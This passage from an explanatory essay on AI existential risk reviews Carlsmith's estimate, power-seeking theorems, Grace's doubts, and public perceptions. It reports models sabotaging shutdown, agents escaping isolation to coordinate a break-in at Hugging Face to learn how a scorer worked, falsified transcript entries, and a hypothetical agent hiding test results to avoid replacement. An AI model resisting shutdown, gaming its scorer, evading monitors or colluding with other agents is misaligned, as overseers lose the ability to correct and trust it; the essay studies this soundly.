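| Building systems with the three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
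| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He called the figures unstable, and when he entered low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

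The table also shows which disagreements matter most. Someone impressed by progress since 2021 might raise the first figure from 65% to 95%, which alone would raise the result only to about 7.5%. Raising both of the 40% figures to 80% instead would raise the result to about 21%. So two people could agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree widely about the risk, because one expects alignment to be easy or expects people to contain the failures.

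Estimates of this type can be too low for several reasons. People hesitate to give high probabilities, so adding steps tends to lower the product. They also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, which can make the later ones look less likely than they should. Catastrophe could also come about without all six steps. But Carlsmith also saw reasons his estimate might be too high. He felt that his scenario was a very specific way for the future to go, and that he mostly discussed it with people who were already worried. The 5% is not directly comparable with the polls on extinction, because the catastrophe in his argument is a permanent loss of power, which some or all of humanity might survive.

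### Why staying on keeps more options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of the reasoning about the coffee robot. It proves that, in certain kinds of environment, keeping options open is the best policy for most goals. A much smaller example shows the idea.

Suppose a system can let people switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose between outcomes B, C and D. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the value it places on each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. If a draw gives A a value of 0.62, B 0.15, C 0.81 and D 0.40, the system does best by staying on and choosing C.

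Each of the four outcomes has a one in four chance of being the best, because nothing distinguishes them before the draw and ties have probability zero. Three of the four require staying on, so the probability that the best outcome requires it is three in four. If staying on leads to *n* outcomes, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 in 100 for 99 outcomes. Anything that brings more outcomes within reach, including more information, raises this probability.

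The system in this example stays on because it can reach more of the outcomes it might want that way than by shutting down, even though none of the goals includes survival. This result doesn't depend on whether the goals are kind or cruel, so giving the system a harmless goal isn't an obvious solution.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that goals are random draws and that the system always makes the best choice for its goal. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the second assumption by extending the theorem to many decision procedures that fall short of optimal choice, as long as changing the goal can redirect them towards different outcomes.

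Random goals are a bigger problem, because developers don't draw goals from a hat. They can train a system to accept shutdown, and they can make resistance costly. Let the values lie evenly between 0 and 1, and let *c* be the cost of resisting (or, equivalently, a trained preference for letting people switch the system off). The share of goals for which resisting is worthwhile becomes

1 − *c* − (1 − *c*ⁿ⁺¹)/(*n* + 1).

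With no penalty for staying on, this reduces to the earlier formula. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the share from 75% to about 27% when staying on leads to three outcomes, and from 99% to 49% when it leads to 99. A penalty of 0.9 lowers the share in the 99-outcome case to 9%. Extra outcomes still favour staying on, but a large enough penalty can outweigh them.

Being able to choose later matters just as much. If the system stays on but chance picks B, C or D, it has to compare A with the average value of the other three. With evenly spread values, staying on is then better only half the time. The same is true if B, C and D differ only in ways that don't affect the system's goals, because they then count as one outcome. For example, a chess program whose only goal concerns a game that ends before its shutdown gains nothing by running longer.

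The example shows that options are valuable to an agent that can use them. It doesn't show whether trained systems have goals anything like random ones. Taking control of the world would also require far more than refusing to be switched off.

### Philosophers on the theorem

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine which choices randomly chosen desires would favour. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve one's desires or allow more choices later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these results only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

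David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading power-seeking theorems. These theorems are meant to support the claim that artificial agents would disempower humanity, which is much stronger than the claim that they would prefer to keep their options open. A student who chooses a broad degree also keeps her options open, but that is not evidence that she wants to take power from others.

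Christian Tarsney replied to the sceptics in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought it might be of little use for prediction. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goal, because one agent may need money and another a laboratory. However, he argued that the claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal.

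Tarsney's reply makes the argument depend heavily on an agent's capability. Instrumental convergence may predict almost nothing specific about an agent that can barely affect its surroundings. The prediction is stronger for agents that could realistically take control, but those are the ones on which we would least like to test it.

### Katja Grace's doubts about goals and values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raised doubts about nearly every premise, though she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern and runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

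Grace first questions the term "goal-directed". In theory, an agent that maximizes a fixed measure of value will take any opportunity to increase it, even buying a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Real systems can't do the calculations this requires. Many might push towards an outcome in familiar settings without searching for strange new ways to bring it about. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy reliably without ever evaluating plans to improve itself or disable its off switch.

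She also doubts that customers would pay for the most goal-directed systems. If a strict maximizer causes damage whenever someone specifies its goal slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to prefer a less goal-directed system. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

Some researchers expect systems to become more consistent maximizers over time, because inconsistency wastes opportunities. Grace replies that a confused system may correct itself badly. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices something odd about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

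Carlsmith avoids part of Grace's objection by not assuming that systems maximize anything. His argument requires systems that plan and that sometimes seek power in pursuit of a faulty goal. An embezzler can ruin a company without stealing at every opportunity. But the objection still leaves open how much goal-directedness is dangerous and how much of it training produces.

Grace also questions how bad a small error in an AI system's values would be. Some versions of the argument assume that values slightly different from human values would be as bad as very different ones. Grace replies that people already disagree about values, so more than one set of values must be acceptable. A system whose values differed from yours about as much as your neighbour's do might be no worse than your neighbour.

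The usual argument that human values are fragile relies on examples in which one whole component is missing. Without a dislike of boredom, for instance, the best future might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but AI image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. She suggests that if AI learns values as well as it learned faces, it may carry out her values better than she does.

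The analogy works well against the idea that a system will fail to *understand* what people want, but less well against the idea that it will understand and do something else. A con artist, for example, has to understand people's values quite well. Grace acknowledges that training might accidentally produce a system that has some other goal but pretends to share human values until it is free to act, and that its real values could then be almost anything. Her optimism about small errors depends on avoiding that case, and Carlsmith was unsure how common to expect it to be.

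### The price of taking over

Even a goal-directed system with a bad goal might not seek power, because the effort could outweigh the benefit. Grace gives the example of wanting a good romance. Controlling the universe would probably help if it took no effort, but it is so difficult and requires so many resources that it never makes sense as a step towards finding a partner. The same is true of nearly every human goal. A system with short-term goals has even less reason to seek power, just as a player trying to win a timed chess game should not spend that time accumulating resources.

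This is the cost *c* in the shutdown example, and its size is an empirical question. AI systems might take power more easily than a person could, because they can copy themselves and work very fast. Grace accepts that it would probably be easier for them, but asks whether it would be easier by enough to turn an absurd plan into the best one.

Grace thinks people tend to overestimate what an individual mind can do. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get water, while an average person today has furniture, electronics and drinks from across the ocean, mostly thanks to other people's accumulated discoveries. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system slightly more intelligent than a person would therefore need access to society's knowledge, and to money, allies and rights that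 people might refuse to give it. Carlsmith agrees that success is far from certain, which is partly why he gives only a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to humanity's permanent loss of power. But Grace also points out that AI systems can absorb much of humanity's written knowledge and may coordinate well with each other.

Grace ends by applying the same argument to corporations. They pursue goals that don't quite match humanity's, seek power, and can do things that no individual can. They cause serious problems, yet few people expect Walmart to end human civilization. One possible answer, which Carlsmith gives for human organizations in general, is that corporations consist of people, whose abilities and values limit what a company does. Grace replies that anyone making the argument should then state such limits explicitly and show that they don't apply to AI, since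 having goals and seeking power is not enough to make the case.

### Whether models resist being switched off

Experiments on shutdown test one small part of the argument. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple tasks in a computer environment. Partway through, the models learned that the environment would shut down before they could finish. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. In some conditions, sabotage occurred in up to 97% of runs.

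Small changes in wording had a large effect on the models' behaviour, which depended on how clearly they were instructed to allow shutdown and whether the wording suggested that their own survival was at stake. They were less likely to obey when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important rules there.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, had already investigated an earlier version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that it was trying to complete its assignment under conflicting instructions. When they told the model that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the tasks, it stopped resisting. They took this as evidence that the model had been confused about what the user wanted, which would explain its resistance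 without assuming a desire to survive.

These results give both sides some support. The technical argument never required a desire to survive, and a model that blocks shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what the coffee robot would do. But a tendency that a clearer instruction can remove, at least in some models, is weak. In the shutdown example's terms, an instruction to put shutdown first added enough to *c* to change the choice, though the later experiments show that instructions don't always add enough. All of these models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, and the models had little opportunity to gain anything beyond a few more completed tasks.

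### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence in one respect, because nobody designed it as a test of power-seeking. The fullest public account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' "chains of thought", the working notes a model writes before it acts.

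OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill, with instructions to exploit one specified weakness in each target program. The test designers estimated that 30–40% of the targets could not be exploited in that way, which was unintended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

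Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had reached in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

The investigators had AI analysts label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The analysts labeled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking existing solutions or records of other runs, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials. They also chose one main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer or getting its code for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

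These figures are rough. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and found that its AI analysts made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases investigators found were obvious small tests. A chain of thought also may not reveal what caused an action. But the finding that the agents were interested in the scorer is fairly secure, because this interest appears in their messages to each other as well as in their private notes, and it fits what they did before the attack.

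Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused on ethical grounds to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, or at least from a hijacked account. Such restraint was rare. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

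### An instrumental goal or a fault of training?

Much of this matches the argument. The agents had been given a task, and they pursued information, credentials and control over computers because those things seemed useful for it. They did or attempted four of the examples of power-seeking that Carlsmith had listed five years earlier: hacking, gaining unauthorized sources of information, resisting attempts to monitor behaviour and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems.

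A narrower explanation is that training had taught the agents to seek high scores. If developers reward a model whenever an automated scorer passes its work, the model may learn to satisfy the scorer by any available means, including cheating when the task is otherwise impossible. Several details fit this explanation better than a general pursuit of power. The agents tried to hide their actions mostly from automated checks and showed little interest in deceiving people. Many had no clear plan for how the attack would help and were just looking for something useful.

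Their attitude to survival was also unlike the coffee robot's. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. One with a large budget left reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero, so "Sacrifice rational." That reasoning is consistent with instrumental convergence, because survival has no instrumental value to an agent that can no longer reach its goal. But an agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing by helping other agents with theirs. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped each other. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

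The two explanations are compatible. An excessive attachment to scores would be an unintended goal of the kind described in the premise about training, and breaking into Hugging Face would be an instrumental step towards it. The episode therefore still fits the argument if it was a fault of training, because the argument starts from such faults. But the narrower explanation changes the forecast. Better tests and rewards might fix most of the problem if it is specific to impossible tests with automated scorers, but it will continue in ordinary use if the agents have learned to treat outside systems as resources whenever a task is hard.

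The incident weakens some of Grace's doubts. She suggested that if AI systems were only mildly goal-directed, they would rarely do anything shocking, but these agents found routes to a passing score that nobody had foreseen. Short-term goals were enough for a serious break-in. Her point that power comes from shared knowledge is still sound, but the agents built up shared knowledge of their own. METR judged that together they reached milestones that even long-running agents could not have reached alone.

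The incident does not resolve her doubt about what taking over would require. The agents sought access that would help with a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests a plan for lasting control. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth step, so in his terms the incident was a warning shot.

METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, all involving major developers' systems, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We can't turn that count into a rate without knowing how many runs went normally. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in the worst incidents and analyse their training data. They could then give the same agents solvable tasks,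 or remove the reward for passing, and see whether the break-ins stop.

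## Why people think an AI would turn against humans

Theusch's summary of *Terminator* leaves out why the robots kill people. The word "robot" first appeared in a play in which robots rebel against humanity, according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). Stories about AI usually give the machines a human motive. They may hate people, resent how people have treated them, want to rule, or become conscious and refuse to obey. Other accounts give the machine no motive and blame whoever is using it.

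| Lay motive | What the AI would need | What the technical argument has in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | A wish to see people suffer | People are in the way, or the goal ignores them |
| Resentment | A sense that people have wronged it | Shutdown or retraining would stop it reaching its goal |
| Wish to dominate | Enjoyment of rank or control | Control is a means to something else |
| Awakening | Consciousness, or a new will of its own | A goal from training that nobody noticed |
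| A human user's aims | Obedience | Nothing, because misuse is a separate path to harm |

The motive people expect an AI to have affects which precautions they favor. Someone who expects resentment might advise treating AI kindly, and someone who expects an awakening might watch for signs of consciousness. Neither precaution would have revealed the wrong goal in the coin experiment.

An AI awakening of the kind shown in films could look a lot like the technical scenario from the outside, since in both a system behaves well for years and then suddenly doesn't. In films this happens because something changes inside the machine, whereas in the technical scenario the system's goal stays the same and it gets its first good opportunity to act on it.

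Polls rarely show which of these motives people have in mind, but experiments give some indirect evidence by changing what people believe about an AI's mind and then measuring how threatening they find AI.

### Independence and feeling

*Mind perception* means seeing a thing as able to feel or to plan and act. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) uses a well-known model with two dimensions. Agency covers capacities such as planning, remembering and self-control, and experience covers feelings such as pain, fear and joy. A robot that rebels because it resents its masters has both, but the technical argument for catastrophic risk requires only some of the agency capacities.

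Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate two similar ideas, autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). In four experiments, they had 2,702 US adults read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In the autonomous version, a breeze cools the room, and Corion turns itself on and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing maths. In the sentient version, the same breeze gives Corion intense pleasure. Other participants read that Corion could not turn itself on, or that it felt nothing.

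Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about robots and AI in general, rather than about Corion. One statement was that AI may harm future generations.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Higher (*d* = 0.28) | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Not tested | Higher (*d* = 0.32) |
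| 3 | 741 | Both | Higher (ηp² = .01) | No significant effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both, without naming them | Higher (ηp² = .003) | No significant effect |

*d* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.28 means that a random reader of the autonomous version would give a higher harm rating than a random reader of the other version about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in ratings that the description explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factor. The values in the last two experiments correspond to the reader of the autonomous version giving the higher rating about 57% and 53% of the time.

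These effects are small, even though the descriptions raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from about 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment. So people can come to see one AI as far more autonomous while fearing AI in general only slightly more. Autonomy also had no significant effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments.

Sentience increased perceived harm only in the second experiment, where the text didn't mention autonomy. But readers of the sentient version also rated Corion as much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64). They may have assumed that anything with feelings also has a will of its own, and worried about the will rather than the feelings. When the later experiments specified autonomy separately, the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. Pauketat and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, but note that ChatGPT had come out by the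 third experiment and may have changed how people reacted.

If that explanation is right, the lay fear is closer to the technical argument than the films suggest, because both concern a system with goals of its own. But they involve different ideas of independence. When Pauketat and colleagues asked people in a pilot study what autonomy involves, the core capacities included free will and changing one's own goals. Corion, for example, drops its maths on a whim. Alignment researchers worry instead about a system that keeps its goal and resists anyone who tries to change it. An assistant that kept abandoning its projects would be useless, but it would have little reason to gather power for any of them.

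### Human-like words and companion videos

News stories often say that AI "thinks", "wants" or "decides". If such words make people expect a revolt, more neutral words should make them worry less about losing control. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using US adults without a background in computer science. The 718 people in the main groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films and products). One version of the language-model text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

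Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with statements about losing control of AI, including one that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The human-like wording appeared to make little or no difference to their answers. The Bayes factor was 7.14 in favour of no effect, meaning the answers were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of a size the researchers considered meaningful. For the texts about language models alone, the Bayes factor was only 1.94, which is too weak to support a conclusion. Because participants read the texts in one sitting, the study also can't show how years of such headlines affect people.

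Another 97 people read published articles about catastrophic risk. One described how an AI's goals might drift and how it might seek power, and another described a simulation in which the model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Afterward, these readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but the result for loss of control was inconclusive.

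The study's design may have hidden a change in that result, because participants rated different statements before and after reading. The earlier statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, were easy to accept, and the later ones were more extreme. Average agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale in the four main groups, but by only 0.14 among those who read about catastrophe. That group ended up agreeing with the later statements more than any other group did, although Hou and colleagues did not test the comparison. A text's claims about AI therefore probably matter more than whether its verbs sound human, at least over an hour.

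The same readers also described a chatbot in more human-like terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor they report is 2.67, just below their own threshold for moderate evidence. If the effect is real, fear of AI may be a cause as well as a result of seeing a mind in it.

Presenting AI as a companion can change what people believe about its mind. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions that might connect with people. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

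People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking (5.00 compared with 4.47) and emotion (2.15 compared with 1.62), but not for bodily capacities. A second study nine months later, with 604 people, found the same overall effect. Some participants first answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model that was often wrong or inconsistent. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had used this model rated the thinking of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not.

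Chen and colleagues did not measure perceived threat, so we don't know whether the companion video made anyone more afraid. In the first study, it left people with less trust in what language models produce than the tool video did (4.31 compared with 4.77). But lower trust doesn't necessarily mean fear, since most of us trust a friend's arithmetic less than a calculator's without fearing the friend.

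### Tools, gods and thieves

Most descriptions of AI that people come up with themselves are friendly. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works. They sorted the 11,790 valid answers using software and their own judgement, and found 20 dominant metaphors. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%).

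Software also scored the answers for warmth and competence. Only the thief metaphor, which appeared in 57 answers (about 0.5%), had a negative average score for warmth. It is the closest to a villain on the list, but these answers describe AI copying other people's work and taking their jobs.

A few answers expressed fear of what AI might do. One person compared it to a tame wolf that could be dangerous, and some mentioned the Terminator. Another person imagined a deity with enough data to make grand decisions but no empathy for the individuals affected, which is fairly close to the indifferent system in the technical argument. The question was about how AI works, so it probably drew out fewer fears than a question about what AI might do.

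AI also seemed more human and friendlier over the period. Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if a language model judged that "he" or "she" would fit it better than "it". The share of such metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%.

The metaphors predicted trust to some extent. Demographic details, the month and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. Human-likeness by itself went with slightly more trust.

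That last result would be surprising if fear of AI came mainly from seeing it as human-like. A friend and a thief are both human-like, but they differ in whether they mean you well. But these are only correlations, and people who already trust AI may choose kinder metaphors for it.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Many stories assume that an AI more intelligent than us will want to rule us. In a remark that introduces his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that they "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that despots exist because natural selection shaped certain circuits in one species of primate, and that other intelligent systems need not have similar circuits.

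*Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) reports Pinker's suggestion that AI might equally develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* similarly argues that if we had evolved from elephants, we might not associate intelligence with dominance, because female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate closely without clear hierarchies.

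A good objection to the lay inference that an intelligent AI would want power is that the ability to prove theorems or write software doesn't imply a desire to give orders. Plenty of brilliant people have no interest in power. However, language models learn from human writing, which is full of tyrants and schemers, so a model might pick up domineering behaviour by imitation, without the evolutionary history behind it in humans. That would depend on the model's training rather than its intelligence.

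The instrumental argument doesn't depend on a system enjoying power, so it survives the objection about male rivalry. Suppose a shipping company gives an agent the job of reducing delays at a port, then decides to replace it with a cheaper system that will allow more delays. If the agent plans ahead and cares only about delays, being replaced is another cause of delay, like a storm or a broken crane. To prevent it, the agent might hide the new system's test results or keep a copy of itself running. It would have the same reason to interfere even if it had no trace of male rivalry.

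The *Scientific American* essay makes a claim close to the orthogonality thesis but draws a different conclusion. It argues that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, so intelligence can serve whatever goals we set. That is reassuring only if people manage to set the goals they intend, and if survival never helps a system like the port agent achieve its goals.

Several commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum post, complained that Pinker had argued about this for years without engaging with instrumental convergence. *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* goes further and says that the chapter in Pinker's book attacks "unserious or non-existent positions". The idea of a machine that wants to dominate does exist, since it has been the plot of popular films for decades, and it is worth arguing against. But doing so doesn't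 answer the reasoning of Omohundro or Bostrom. Sceptics of that reasoning would do better to use Grace's doubts about goal-directedness and about how much effort seizing power would take.

### Whether a machine must be conscious to be dangerous

Another common inference, meant to be reassuring, is that AI can't turn on anyone because it is only a program and doesn't feel or want anything. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers about AI that can experience the world, including by feeling pleasure or pain. Among those who rated the statement, 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experience, while 14% and 25% disagreed.

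These answers don't show that people consider an unconscious AI safe, because someone could find both kinds dangerous and the conscious kind worse. But another result suggests why some people might consider it safe. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think so about any of the abilities on the list. Someone who believes difficult work requires consciousness can reasonably conclude that an unconscious machine could never do enough to threaten humanity.

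That reasoning assumes a link between consciousness and ability that looks weak. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 5%, and the researchers' was 1%. Two years later, the agents at OpenAI planned and carried out a break-in, and its effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents felt anything.

The technical argument doesn't depend on consciousness either. The system in the shutdown example doesn't need to feel pleased or afraid to make its calculation, just as a chess program can trap your queen without feeling hostile toward you. Proof that computers can't be conscious wouldn't require changing any of Carlsmith's six probabilities.

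Ordinary users have to judge what is inside an AI from its behaviour because, as *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out, they know these systems through conversation and have no information about their inner workings. Developers also design current models to imitate human behaviour, which can make users feel that there is "someone" in there. People who feel safe because they believe AI isn't conscious may therefore become frightened when chatbots get better at small talk, even if the chatbots are no more likely to do harm. They might also stay calm about a program that runs a power station and has a badly chosen goal, because it doesn't talk to them.

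Consciousness could still matter in other ways, because a system that could suffer might have something like a grievance, or might understand suffering well enough to avoid causing it. Neither the public nor the researchers in the survey reached a consensus on whether conscious AI would treat humanity more morally.

Operators who think a dangerous AI system can suffer may also hesitate to switch it off, which would give it extra time even if it did nothing to resist. Describing Corion as sentient generally made participants more concerned about how people treat AI. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 49% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience should have rights such as maintenance and access to energy.

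### When the motive belongs to a person

In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% feared human users more than autonomous agents, while 33% feared the agents more. The majority may be thinking of a different risk, and haven't necessarily misunderstood alignment. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also treats malicious use as a risk separate from loss of control. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% covers only systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so any danger from misuse would be additional.

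The argument from misuse avoids the most disputed part of the technical argument, the claim that training will produce a system with bad goals. Some people already have bad goals and mostly lack the means to carry them out. If a system has 500 million users and one in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could, the developer's safeguards have to stop all 500 of those people, including those who pretend to be students or vaccine researchers.

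When AI is involved in harm, people tend to blame the humans more than the AI, though not overwhelmingly. Hou and colleagues gave participants six scenarios before they had read anything, ranging from a wrong homework answer to a deliberate misinformation campaign. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI from most responsible (1) to least (3). The average rank was about 1.8 for the user, 2.0 for the developer and 2.2 for the AI.

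Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in machines, thought the danger of a machine comes from "what man makes of it", and Pinker endorses this view. The phrase is a fair summary of misuse, but it can obscure the difference between misuse and misalignment, because people make misaligned systems too.

Someone who worries only about misalignment or only about misuse could easily recommend a measure that makes the other danger worse. A system that always obeyed its user and always accepted shutdown would relieve many of the worries about misalignment, but it would also help a terrorist. To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse some instructions, so the models sometimes override the person in charge.

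The two paths combine when a person gives a harmful goal to a capable agent. For example, an extortionist might tell an agent to keep a hospital's network locked until the hospital pays. The job may take weeks, and the agent is more likely to succeed if it steals extra passwords, hides its activity and copies itself to other computers. Even if the extortionist asked for none of this, the behavior follows from instrumental convergence, just as it would with a harmless goal.

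He might then lose his nerve and tell the agent to stop. If its training has made it accept such orders, the attack ends. If not, he becomes an obstacle to the goal, like the hospital's engineers. He may have caused this himself by removing the developer's safety training so that the agent would help him.

A misaligned AI system could also use people. Human helpers would be useful to a system with no body or bank account, and bribery and blackmail, two of Carlsmith's examples, are ways to get them. The helpers would have ordinary motives like greed or fear and might never learn that they were working for an AI.

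Police investigating the hospital attack might record it as misuse, while the hospital's engineers might call it misalignment, and both would be partly right. Arresting the criminal would usually end an ordinary extortion attack, but here someone would still have to find the copies of the AI.

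## The belief that an AI with access to all our data would harm us

The agent in the hospital attack has to steal its passwords, but many people expect a future AI to already know everything about everyone. *There will be less privacy, of course* (Kelley, Cornejo and colleagues, 2023) quotes a Russian respondent who predicted that "the AI will have access to ALL information" but did not say what the AI would do with it.

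A prediction like that leaves the motive open, and people seem to fill it in at least four ways:

1. An AI that reads the whole record of human conduct will judge us and act on its verdict.
2. An AI trained on that record will copy the worst of it.
3. An AI that can read my files can expose, impersonate or manipulate me.
4. Whoever owns the AI and the data will gain power over everyone else.

These claims need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse. If an AI judged us or copied our worst conduct, the data would have changed what it tries to do. But data could help a system or a person that already had a reason to do harm become better at exposing people or ruling over them, without changing its aims.

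### How common the four claims are

Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, surveyed 10,011 people in ten countries in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out. About half (49%) expected AI to reduce privacy within ten years. Among eleven areas of life, only job availability drew more negative answers (51%). The researchers also asked people to describe in their own words how AI would affect privacy. Coders sorted the answers, which averaged about ten words, into themes.

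| Theme | What people described | All ten countries | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly personal | Intimate data, and conclusions from it that others can use to influence people | 31% | 42% | 17% |
| Data at risk | Large, linked collections that can leak or attract hackers | 29% | 35% | 15% |
| State and surveillance | Constant monitoring and government control | 12% | 25% | 15% |
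| Without consent | Collection that people didn't agree to or know about | 5% | 8% | 2% |

An answer could count under several themes or none. Answers about highly personal data and data at risk mostly express the fear of exposure, and answers about the state mostly express the fear of whoever owns the data. But the themes match the fears only loosely. For example, one Russian respondent expected advertising so personal that it would "literally force you to make the decisions the advertiser wants", which combines manipulation with corporate power. Because the answers were unprompted, they probably understate how many people share each fear.

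These worries don't seem to come from simple ignorance. People who described AI as "technology that can learn or think" had 3.13 times the odds of expecting less privacy compared with people who weren't sure what AI was. If 25% of the unsure group expected less privacy, for example, about 51% of the other group would. But people who had heard a great amount about AI were somewhat less worried than those who had heard a moderate amount. Kelley and colleagues concluded that the public's privacy concerns were well reasoned and broadly in line with those of experts.

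No survey seems to measure the belief that an AI would judge humanity from its record, and none of the four themes covers it. A person in China wrote that you can't dress freely at home "in case AI is out of control", but a fear of being watched by an AI doesn't necessarily include a fear of being judged by it.

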